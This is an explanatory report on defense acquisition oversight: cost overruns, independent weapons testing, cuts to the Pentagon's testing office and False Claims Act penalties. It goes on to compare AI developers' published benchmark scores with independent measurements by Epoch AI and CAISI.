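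When McNicol left out total package contracts, average cost growth still fell from 65% before the reforms to 35% in the 1970s, but with only 12 programs left from the 1960s, he could not rule out chance. Extreme overruns, which he now defined as growth of at least 134%, still became much rarer, falling from two of the 12 earlier programs to two of the 91 that the Pentagon approved in lean years after the reforms. Banning total package contracts therefore seems to have helped, but it does not account for the whole improvement.

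In the 1990s the Pentagon tried another arrangement, called total system performance responsibility. The contractor promised to meet broad performance goals, and the government gave up much of its usual supervision. Officials expected this to save money, and they put the savings into the baselines before achieving them. SBIRS-High, the missile-warning satellite system, then overran by 299%, and a family of launch rockets by 251%. On some programs the government had cut too many engineers to monitor progress properly, and on others it had not required the contractor to hand over data that the government needed. The Pentagon stopped using the arrangement in 2002.

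McNicol suggests that such contracts, rather than a general weakening of reviews, may have caused the worst overruns of the late 1990s. The two explanations overlap, because a contract that removes the government's engineers and data also reduces oversight. The evidence cannot show whether strong milestone reviews would have prevented the damage under the same contracts.

Starting in 1987, the Pentagon also exempted some programs from its purchasing regulations. It granted the exemptions after officials had set most of the baselines, so any savings should have shown up as lower cost growth. Cost growth averaged 10% in five of the exempt programs and 5% in other programs approved when money was plentiful, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures leave out two exempt programs with total package contracts and the Titan IV rocket, whose unit cost more than tripled. The regulations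 may still have been a nuisance, and McNicol did not measure whether the exemptions saved time, but there is no sign that the regulations were a major source of cost.

### Independent cost estimates

The Pentagon has had its own analysts estimate the cost of major programs since January 1972, when it set up the forerunner of today's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation. Estimators mostly start from what similar parts of earlier weapons actually cost, so they already use a kind of reference class. The difficulty is deciding which earlier parts are similar enough.

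It is hard to say how much more accurate these analysts are than program offices. McNicol measured cost growth from the baseline that officials approved, which could have followed the program office's estimate, the independent one or a compromise, so his figures cannot show whose forecast was closer. Comparing their accuracy would require both estimates and the final cost for the same programs, adjusted for later changes in quantity and capability.

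Comparing an estimate with a program's final cost could mislead, because the budget affects what the program spends. Suppose a program office estimates $10 billion and independent analysts estimate $13 billion. If officials budget $13 billion, the office has less reason to economize and may spend all of it. The independent estimate would then look accurate even if $11 billion would have been enough.

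Independent estimates do not seem to have been enough on their own. After 1972, programs approved in lean years continued to exceed their projected costs by more than a third on average, although independent analysts were reviewing them. Either the analysts shared the program offices' optimism, or officials did not follow the analysts' advice.

Lorell and colleagues found that Air Force officials ignored the analysts in some cases. In the 1990s, officials apparently included the expected savings from lighter supervision in some baselines, even though independent analysts in the Air Force and the defense secretary's office objected. McNicol thinks reviewers may also have struggled when budgets were tight because each program arrived with more problems and the services fought harder against any change that would add to its cost.

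An independent estimate is more useful if officials have to adopt it or explain in writing why they chose a lower figure. Keeping the rejected estimates would also let auditors check later which figures were right, which would give the next official better grounds for choosing between competing estimates.

### Technology-maturity reviews

McNicol thinks that, apart from the ban on total package contracts, the most important of Packard's changes was probably the extra stage for proving technology. He could not test this directly because the Pentagon's standard reports usually leave out the date that stage began. He bases this judgment on the history of the reforms and on the fall in extreme overruns that followed.

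GAO judges a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels. It generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, which requires a demonstration in realistic conditions. For satellites it accepts level 6, because testing in space is difficult. GAO found that leading companies wait until a product's technologies are mature before they start developing it, and it wants the Pentagon to do the same.

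Of the 40 programs on the Pentagon's five-year route, 18 began with immature technologies, some at readiness level 3 or 4. GAO also found that 11 programs had started since 2018 without identifying their critical technologies, which makes it impossible to judge whether those technologies are ready. For one of these programs, the XM30 combat vehicle, the Army identified the critical technologies seven years after the program joined the route, and then rated several of them immature.

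The F-15EX fighter entered the route with all its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. By contrast, two hypersonic weapons that began with immature technologies are at least a year late in moving to the next stage.

This comparison probably exaggerates what a maturity rule would achieve. The F-15EX is an updated version of a fighter that has been flying since the 1970s, so it was an easier project in other ways too. If the Pentagon had made the hypersonic programs wait for mature technology, they might not have delivered a weapon any sooner. But the government would have known more about the technology before promising a date and committing most of the money.

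Pentagon policy excludes programs that focus mainly on developing technology from the five-year route, but it does not clearly require mature technology at the start. Until the department carries out GAO's recommendation, a program can enter with unproven technology despite the five-year deadline.

Some ordinary programs also depart from "fly before you buy". The Air Force planned to decide on initial production of the T-7A training jet in April 2026, about two years before it expects to finish most of the development testing. GAO warns that such overlap often leads to delays and higher costs. The program office replies that it will buy the jets in stages, checking the results before each one, and that waiting is also risky because pilots are training in 60-year-old aircraft. The reply is reasonable, but the checks will protect the Air Force only if it is willing to stop buying when a test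 goes badly.

### The Nunn-McCurdy law and the Sentinel missile

Once a Pentagon program is under way, the main warning of rising costs comes from the Nunn-McCurdy law of 1982. The law had two thresholds when the Sentinel missile program triggered it in 2024. The Pentagon had to notify Congress if a program's unit cost rose at least 15% above its current baseline or 30% above its original one. At 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original, the breach was critical, and the defense secretary had to end the program or certify, among other things, that it was essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do the job.

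The threat of cancellation is weaker than it sounds. McNicol found that the Pentagon kept most programs with high cost growth. Cancellations clustered in two periods when money for buying weapons was falling sharply, in the late 1980s and early 1990s and again after 2009. That suggests the Pentagon cancels programs mainly when it runs short of money, regardless of the law on overruns. McNicol did not test the law's effect because he saw little chance of isolating it, as Congress closed the law's main loophole in 2005, when budgets were generous and overruns were small.

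Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III. Much of the work is construction. The switch to Sentinel involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026).

Published figures for Sentinel's overrun differ widely. In January 2024 the Air Force reported growth of at least 37% on a program it had priced at about $96 billion, which implies an increase of roughly $35 billion. GAO's June 2026 report gives a similar increase. In July 2024, after a full review, the Pentagon put the total at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 baseline. That implies a baseline of about $78 billion and an increase of about $63 billion. Inflation explains part of the difference between the two starting points, because the lower one is in 2020 prices. Comparing the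 two increases requires checking which estimate each one starts from and which year's prices it uses.

The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024 despite the overrun, but it also withdrew the program's approval for full development, so the program had to pass that review again. In February 2026, officials expected a new decision by the end of the year (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). The Air Force was still changing its plans in October, when it was considering buying land for 120 new silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* noted that new cost figures were not yet ready. On December 5, Wolfe reported that the Pentagon was close to approving full development again (2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel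 EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

The law made the Pentagon tell Congress about Sentinel's overrun, produce a new estimate and reconsider the design. But when the overrun triggered these requirements, the program had already been in full development for more than three years, and the missiles it was meant to replace were aging. With a realistic estimate in 2020, officials could have compared Sentinel with cheaper options before spending that time and money.

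## Independent testing, certified data and penalties

The Pentagon tests weapons to find out whether they work, but before 1983 the people in charge of the tests had reasons to want the weapons to pass. The armed services tested their own weapons, and the Pentagon office that oversaw them answered to the officials who managed weapons buying. In 1983 Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E. The Senate approved the law 91 to 5. According to a 2026 letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office, Congress acted in response to scandals over weak testing, including those involving the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

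### Tests that flattered the weapon

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis, to shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Critics reported that the target in one early trial was a hovering drone helicopter fitted with reflectors that made it show up more clearly on radar. A hit in those conditions is weak evidence of how the gun would perform against a pilot who dodges or hides behind trees. In 1985 the Army tested the gun more realistically, with the new office watching. The results were poor, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

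Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the Bradley, an armored infantry carrier, as another reason for the 1983 law. The Army did not fully work out how to test it until late in development, and the vehicle could not meet its requirements for weight, operating in water and troop capacity.

A better-known dispute over the Bradley, a few years later, was about what would happen to the crew if the vehicle was hit. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who worked on testing at the Pentagon, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys carrying fuel and ammunition. He accused the Army of avoiding this, for instance by filling the fuel tanks with water. Army engineers replied that they would learn more by measuring the damage to one part at a time than by burning whole vehicles. A fire does destroy much of the evidence of how it spread, but burning fuel and exploding ammunition were among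 the main dangers to the crew, so a test without them could not show whether soldiers would survive.

In 1986 Congress required live-fire testing. Before full production, testers must take a vehicle loaded for combat and fire at it with the kinds of weapon an enemy is likely to use. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Congress gave responsibility for these tests to DOT&E. The Defense Science Board (2008), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wrote that another testing office had this responsibility first and that DOT&E took over later.

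The Army could have reported every result for both weapons truthfully and still left a false impression, because it had chosen the target or the load. Under outside control, people who did not need the weapon to pass had a say in those choices.

### What the office can do

DOT&E is independent because it reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress, not through the officials who run weapons programs, and because it has the power to approve the military services' test plans. In fiscal year 2008, it approved 68 overall test plans or strategies and 86 detailed plans for operational tests. It also wrote eight of the reports required before full production. The law bars the contractor's employees from taking part in these operational tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

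CNN reported that DOT&E cannot legally stop a program when it finds a problem. Its influence depends on others reading its reports. LaPlante, the former head of weapons buying, called the office "the hammer" because a service that tests badly can expect Congress to hear about it. He doubted that the Air Force's own test center had the clout to get faults fixed.

This arrangement protects the office from the services much better than from the defense secretary, who can decide how many people work there.

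### Passing the specification and failing the mission

A weapon can meet every written requirement and still be of little use, because the requirements reduce a mission to a short list of measurable targets that may leave out what matters. DOT&E's *The Value of Operational Testing and Evaluation* (2014) describes several such cases.

| System | What the requirement measured | What testers found |
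|---|---|---|
| P-8A patrol aircraft, meant to hunt submarines | Flying a set distance with a set number of sonar buoys, and communicating with certain radios | Important deficiencies, which the Navy set out to fix with better long-range sensors |
| Sensors for infantry brigades | Images recognizable as human faces at set distances | Enemy soldiers easily spotted the antennas and fooled the sensors, so most images were false alarms |
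| Remote minehunting vehicle | Hours between serious failures, leaving out its sensor | 31 hours when testers counted failures as its users would, against 193 under the official rules |
| Gray Eagle drone | Reliability of each major subsystem | Subsystems fell well short, but the unit still had enough drones ready to fly |

The Army canceled the infantry sensors it found unnecessary, even though they met their specifications. By contrast, it had set the Gray Eagle drone's reliability targets higher than necessary because it assumed that most breakdowns would end a mission. Testers discovered this by giving the drones to a fully equipped unit working at a wartime pace, and DOT&E rated the system suitable.

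DOT&E chose these examples to show its own value, so they cannot show how often requirements mislead. They show that an independent tester can raise an official's opinion of a product as well as lower it. An agency that buys an AI model for its score on a public benchmark runs the same risk as the buyer of the infantry sensors, because the benchmark tasks may be easier than the agency's actual work.

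### How often weapons failed

DOT&E judges whether a weapon is "effective", meaning that ordinary troops can carry out the mission with it, and "suitable", which includes being reliable and easy enough to maintain. The Defense Science Board reported that about half the programs that had finished their main operational test since 2000 fell short on one or both. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008) put the failure rate for suitability as high as 80% for some types of equipment.

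The Navy did somewhat better. In 264 operational tests between 1999 and 2007, its systems were effective about 86% of the time and suitable about 67% of the time. Systems failed in at least one of these ways in between a third and just under half of the tests, depending on how much the two kinds of failure overlapped. Like the Pentagon as a whole, the Navy had more trouble with reliability than with performance.

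In those years, an official who knew only that a weapon was about to enter its main operational test should have given it roughly an even chance of passing. By then the program had usually been in development for years, and its managers had declared it ready.

The Defense Science Board found that reviews held just before the test usually identified a weapon's major shortcomings, and that the official who certified it as ready usually knew the risk. Serious reliability problems still rarely delayed the test, because money was short and the services wanted the equipment quickly. The failure rate therefore partly reflects how often programs went ahead despite known problems. Similarly, a regulator who asks an AI developer only whether a model is ready for release could get a confident "yes" from someone who has seen warnings that it isn't.

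The Board blamed changes in the 1990s for much of the problem. Programs no longer ran weapons early in development to find what broke and redesign it, a process engineers call reliability growth. The government had also lost many of its own testers. The Army's command for technical testing went from 1,836 soldiers in 1991 to 61 in 2007. Several of the extreme cost overruns in McNicol's data also date from these years of lighter supervision. But weapons were becoming more complex at the same time, and the Board thought many of the problems would probably have occurred even without most of the reforms.

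It also warned that "no amount of testing" would make up for a program that had not planned for reliability from the start. A test can stop officials from believing a false claim, but engineers still have to fix the weapon. They sometimes do, as with a version of the Stryker vehicle for detecting chemical and biological weapons. DOT&E rated it unsuitable because its sensors and other equipment were unreliable, although the official requirement had covered only the basic vehicle. A senior Pentagon official ordered improvements before the Army could field it, the manufacturer made them, and the vehicle passed a later test.

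These failure rates are nearly 20 years old, so they are a weak guide to today's weapons.

### Whether testing causes delay

Program managers have long complained that testers slow them down. In the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011), the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, Ashton Carter, and the director of DOT&E, Michael Gilmore, reported on two reviews of this complaint. Gilmore's office examined 40 programs with significant delays. Problems found during testing caused some of the delay in 37 of them. The testing itself caused some of the delay in seven but was never the main cause. Among 76 recent programs, operational testing made up about 1% of total cost, excluding test ranges and other facilities.

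DOT&E had an obvious interest in that result. The other review deserves more weight because Carter's side of the Pentagon commissioned an independent team to investigate the complaints. The team found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or time.

The main finding also depends on how one assigns blame for delays. If testers discover that a radio fails in the rain and the program takes a year to fix it, the review attributes that year to the radio. A critic could answer that without the test the Army would have received the radio a year earlier, and that soldiers might have preferred a flawed radio to none. Whether the fix is worth a year depends on the flaw, and the officials outside DOT&E who make that decision would not know about the flaw without the test.

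The 2011 reviews mostly covered programs that took many years. A six-month test takes up a tenth of the schedule on the newer five-year route, so it matters more there than in a 12-year program.

Some of the delay and cost of testing was also avoidable. The Defense Science Board thought that planning technical and operational tests separately lengthened schedules and raised costs, and that operational testers too often refused to use data from tests run by others. According to Senator Warren's office, GAO found in December 2025 that the policies governing most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early. Earlier involvement could save time, but only if testers were available to do the work.

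### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), left DOT&E with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office could ask for some of its contractor support back after 60 days.

The Pentagon's testing office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO later counted 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By GAO's count, the order removed about three-quarters of the authorized posts. The office had regained some by January 2026, bringing the total to 45.

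GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects a year after the order. The number of programs DOT&E oversees had fallen from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left DOT&E's oversight list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reported that the office no longer oversees operational testing of the Army's new rifle, the XM7.

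DOT&E's staff shrank faster than its list of programs. The office had about two programs for each authorized civilian post before the order, nearly six when staffing was lowest, and just under four by early 2026. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped the work of the contractor that kept it, the Institute for Defense Analyses.

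Programs on the five-year route get the least oversight. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on DOT&E's list, according to Military Times, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO reported that some DOT&E staff worry the services could choose this faster route to avoid testing, but it did not report that any service had done so. The law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

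### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth based his claim that some of the office's work was redundant on an internal review. Critics suspected that he wanted to protect Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile shield, from embarrassing tests. The Pentagon told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". In November 2025 Hegseth gave a broader reason for speeding up weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting a higher chance of buying weapons that fall short in return for a lower chance that troops go without weapons they need.

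That can be a sensible trade if an enemy is improving quickly. Congress would need an estimate of both risks to judge it, but Senator Warren's office complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. DOT&E also missed Congress's deadline to report on how the cuts affected testing.

GAO acknowledged that the reorganization streamlined some processes. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed to run the office, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. He plans to draw more on data from other sources, including contractors' own tests. The Defense Science Board also wanted more such sharing. Sharing saves time, but a contractor can choose easy conditions for its tests, as the Army did for the Sergeant York, so testers need to know how the contractor produced the data, which will be harder for an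 office with fewer experts to check.

The public has also lost easy access to the results. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to the watchdog group POGO, which reposted copies. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is reasonable, since AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts. But the law requires an unclassified annual report, and DOT&E can put sensitive findings in a classified version. The office had kept reports off the web before. Tom Christie, who ran it from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking behind withholding one report was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Without the reports, outsiders will find it much harder to calculate a newer failure rate to compare with the figures from 2008.

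### What the cuts cannot yet show

Nobody has identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. GAO warned of a higher risk of "undocumented shortfalls". Its evidence came largely from interviews with DOT&E's remaining staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office.

Weapons take years to reach troops, so it is too early to expect clear results, and even later results may be hard to interpret. If testers examine fewer weapons and report fewer failures, the Pentagon could present the drop as an improvement, while critics could attribute it to reduced testing. Researchers would get better evidence by following the programs that left DOT&E's list and comparing the faults troops find in them with faults in similar programs that stayed. They would have to exclude programs that left because they had finished testing or been canceled.

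### Certified cost data

Testing exposes false claims but carries no penalty for making them. The government has two main legal tools for imposing one, and the milder tool concerns prices.

When the Pentagon negotiates with a single supplier, the company knows its own costs and the Pentagon does not. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires companies to hand over their cost data in large negotiations of this kind and to certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. If the data turn out to be defective, the government can cut the price by the amount it overpaid and charge interest, without having to prove that anyone lied.

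Suppose a company is negotiating to sell the Pentagon 100 radars. A supplier has just offered it a component for $80,000, but the company gives the Pentagon an older quote of $100,000. The price is then at least $2 million too high, and the government can recover the difference. Now suppose the company predicts that each radar will take 1,000 hours to build, but its workers take only 800. If it disclosed all the records behind its prediction, it can generally keep the extra profit, because the prediction was a judgment and federal purchasing rules describe certified cost data as "factual, not judgmental". The company must disclose the facts behind a forecast, but it does not certify that the forecast will come true.

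The law also guards against overstated costs, which help a company negotiate a higher price, whereas most cost overruns stem from understated costs. People seeking approval for a program benefit from making its costs look low, and they can do so by combining accurate records with optimistic assumptions.

The duty has large exceptions, including contracts with enough competition and products that a company also sells commercially. Many of frontier developers' sales to government would probably be exempt, because they sell much the same models to businesses.

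### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is a tougher tool. Congress passed it in 1863, during the Civil War, because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts.

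The Act also lets someone who knows of a fraud sue on the government's behalf. That person usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case, or 25% to 30% if it does not. The reward encourages insiders to come forward, which matters because the best evidence of a false claim is usually inside the company, where auditors may not know to look for it.

In October 2024 Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, agreed to pay $428 million to settle allegations under the Act. Most of the allegations were that it had given the Pentagon false data about its labor and material costs. In a related criminal case, Raytheon admitted that false information in two negotiations had led the Pentagon to overpay by about $111 million. A former employee who had sued received $4.2 million. The allegations went back to 2009, so a successful case can come long after the government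 has paid.

Raytheon's case concerned past and present costs, which investigators could compare with the company's books. Dishonest forecasts are harder to punish. If a contractor promises a missile by 2030 and delivers it in 2034, the delay alone doesn't show that the promise was dishonest. The government would have to show that the company did not believe its own date or knew facts that made it unrealistic. That is possible in principle, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2012, in a case against Lockheed Martin, that a deliberately low bid can violate the Act if the company never intended to charge that price. But someone would still have to find the more realistic figure that the company kept to itself.

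A case can also be harder to win if officials knew a statement was false and paid anyway. A false statement counts under the Act only if it matters to the decision to pay, and the company can argue that the statement didn't affect theirs. Program offices often share a contractor's optimism, and sometimes create it, so this defense could apply to many of the low estimates behind cost overruns.

### AI companies that sell to the government

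The Act applies to AI vendors as it does to any other contractor. In National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), lawyers who advise contractors list the statements most likely to cause trouble. They include:

- overstating a model's accuracy or readiness
- implying that someone has validated it in conditions where nobody has
- failing to disclose known limitations
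- misdescribing the source or quality of the training data
- billing for AI development that people mostly did by hand

Nearly all of these concern facts that existed when the company made the statement, so an investigator could check them against test logs, training records and timesheets. The lawyers say that the Justice Department is increasingly active in this area, but they do not name a case or a sum recovered, and law firms gain business when contractors worry. The threat of enforcement may still make claims easier to check, because the lawyers advise contractors to define what they mean by AI, document how they tested it and avoid vague promises about autonomy.

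A claim about an AI model's accuracy that was true at the time of the bid may become false after the vendor updates the model. The lawyers recommend that vendors keep records of each version to show that updates did not weaken the promised capabilities. A government buyer could require those records in the contract, along with the vendor's own test data. Some weapons contracts of the late 1990s failed to secure such test data.

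Governments also need staff to read the records. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). An understaffed government buyer will depend more on whistleblowers, who can report only what they happen to know.

A developer that exaggerates a safeguard in a bid to a federal agency may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Act usually does not apply if the developer makes the same statement only in a system card or to a regulator, because no government payment is involved. Officials then need a separate law to penalize the developer.

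## What outside checks have found about AI capability claims

Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark within days of a model's release, but few organizations do so systematically. Most of the useful comparisons come from CAISI, the US government's testing body, and from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks on new models and publishes the scores.

### Scores that held up

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it used the best model that it had also tested itself. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure, which leaves seven pairs that compare a developer's own claim with an outside measurement.

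| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

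Six of the seven differences favor the developer, but the average is only 1.1 points. Epoch's scores have standard errors of two to three points, so chance could easily produce a difference that small. The check is also too imprecise to detect a small exaggeration, but it would probably have detected one of ten points, and no exaggeration that large appeared.

In 2026 CAISI reproduced the GPQA scores that two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had reported for their newest models. It used the developers' figures as a reference to check that it had set the models up properly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reproduced the company's score on a mathematics contest. For its own mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who ignored the developer's instructions could have mistaken that difference for exaggeration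 by Z.ai.

One of Z.ai's broader claims was that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI also agreed that, at its release, it was probably the strongest coding model among those whose files anyone can download.

### Same benchmark, different test

The GPQA benchmark is easy to repeat because the model only has to pick one of four answers. Other benchmarks leave testers many more decisions about how to run them, so two scores with the same label can come from different tests.

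OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example. In December 2024, the company said the model could solve 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. After o3's public release in April 2025, Epoch measured about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every public version was smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use. The 25% score may therefore have been accurate, but for a model that customers could not buy. An agency that had planned a purchase around that score would have received a model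 that was much weaker at mathematics.

Meta also benefited from testing one version and releasing another. In April 2025 it entered Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned the version it entered for conversation, and that version came second. TechCrunch reported that the public version ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the tuning in its launch material, but few readers would have guessed how much it affected the ranking. Meta's GPQA score for the same model was within three points of Epoch's, so a developer can report one result fairly and another misleadingly.

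Developers and outside testers can get different scores for the same model when it works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models must fix real faults in open-source software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a score of 80.6% for DeepSeek's top model, while CAISI (2026) measured 74%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) compares the company's 76.3% with 68% on Epoch's setup.

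An agent depends on a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. DeepSeek built its own scaffold and let the model take up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard scaffold and capped the amount of text the model could process. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Both effects are larger than the gaps for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.1.

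CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', but that doesn't fully explain the DeepSeek result. CAISI's score for DeepSeek's model was nearly seven points lower than the one in DeepSeek's report, while its score for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was only about two points lower (79% against 80.8%). DeepSeek may have fitted its scaffold closely to its own model, or CAISI's scaffold may happen to suit Opus. Chance could account for some of the difference, because CAISI's score for DeepSeek's model has a margin of almost three points either way.

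Outside testers make mistakes too, and most of their mistakes lower the score. When Anthropic ran a coding benchmark with strict memory limits, almost 6% of tasks failed because of the computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that removing the limits raised the same model's score by six points. Epoch had to test GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its automated connection kept timing out. Epoch also found that some companies that host open models return incomplete answers, which a careless tester would mark as wrong.

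A developer has a strong incentive to keep looking for such faults until its score stops rising. Outsiders usually have less time and know the model less well. Part of the gap between their scores therefore reflects effort, and an official who attributes all of it to exaggeration will discount the developer's claim too much. Anthropic recommends doubting leads of less than three points on agent benchmarks unless the test conditions match.

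A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems. The model solved six problems, or 13%, each time, but not all the same ones. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded raises the score to 17%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports. The combined score is reasonable if someone can recognize the right answer, but it overstates the model's usefulness if the user would have to guess which answer to trust.

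These choices can produce very different "best" scores. In October 2026 Morph, a company that sells coding tools, listed three best scores for SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding test. The highest scores under standard conditions were 61.5% on public problems and 51.5% on private ones, both for Muse Spark 1.1. The highest score from a developer's own testing was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the score is supposed to mean

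A correct score may not measure what the buyer needs. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, a small company that advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. Workado had built the product on a model trained to classify academic writing. The company agreed to stop making accuracy claims it could not support.

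The coding benchmark SWE-bench counts a fix as successful if it passes automated tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed. At that rate, a model that scores 60% would produce an acceptable fix on about 30% of first attempts.

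METR warns against treating the rejected fixes as evidence of a limit on what the models can do. A human programmer would revise a rejected fix after hearing the objections, but the study didn't give the models that chance. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write better code.

### Which benchmarks a developer reports

Developers can also give a misleading impression without inflating any score, by publishing the tests on which their model does well. The clearest case is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

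| Benchmark, as measured by CAISI | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% |

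DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics questions but trailed by 14 to 17 points on the rest. The hacking questions are public, so leaked answers cannot fully explain the gap. The model may be worse at the kinds of work that DeepSeek did not measure.

On CAISI's combined scale, DeepSeek V4 would solve about a quarter of tasks at a difficulty where Opus 4.6 solves half. The eight-month lag depends partly on CAISI giving equal weight to science, mathematics, software, hacking and abstract reasoning. As a US agency, CAISI might also like to find that Chinese models are behind, but it limited its room for bias by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

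DeepSeek was also more modest than CAISI's comparison suggests. CAISI calculated the two-month lag from DeepSeek's figures, and DeepSeek did not claim it. DeepSeek wrote in its report that its model and other leading open models still trail their closed rivals on coding tasks.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's capability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on GPQA. Many strong models now do so well on GPQA that the test barely separates them, so a near tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GLM-5.2 was significantly behind even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

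Z.ai published no results for hacking ability, which a regulator might care about more than coding ability. Readers can easily miss a gap like that in a long table of scores.

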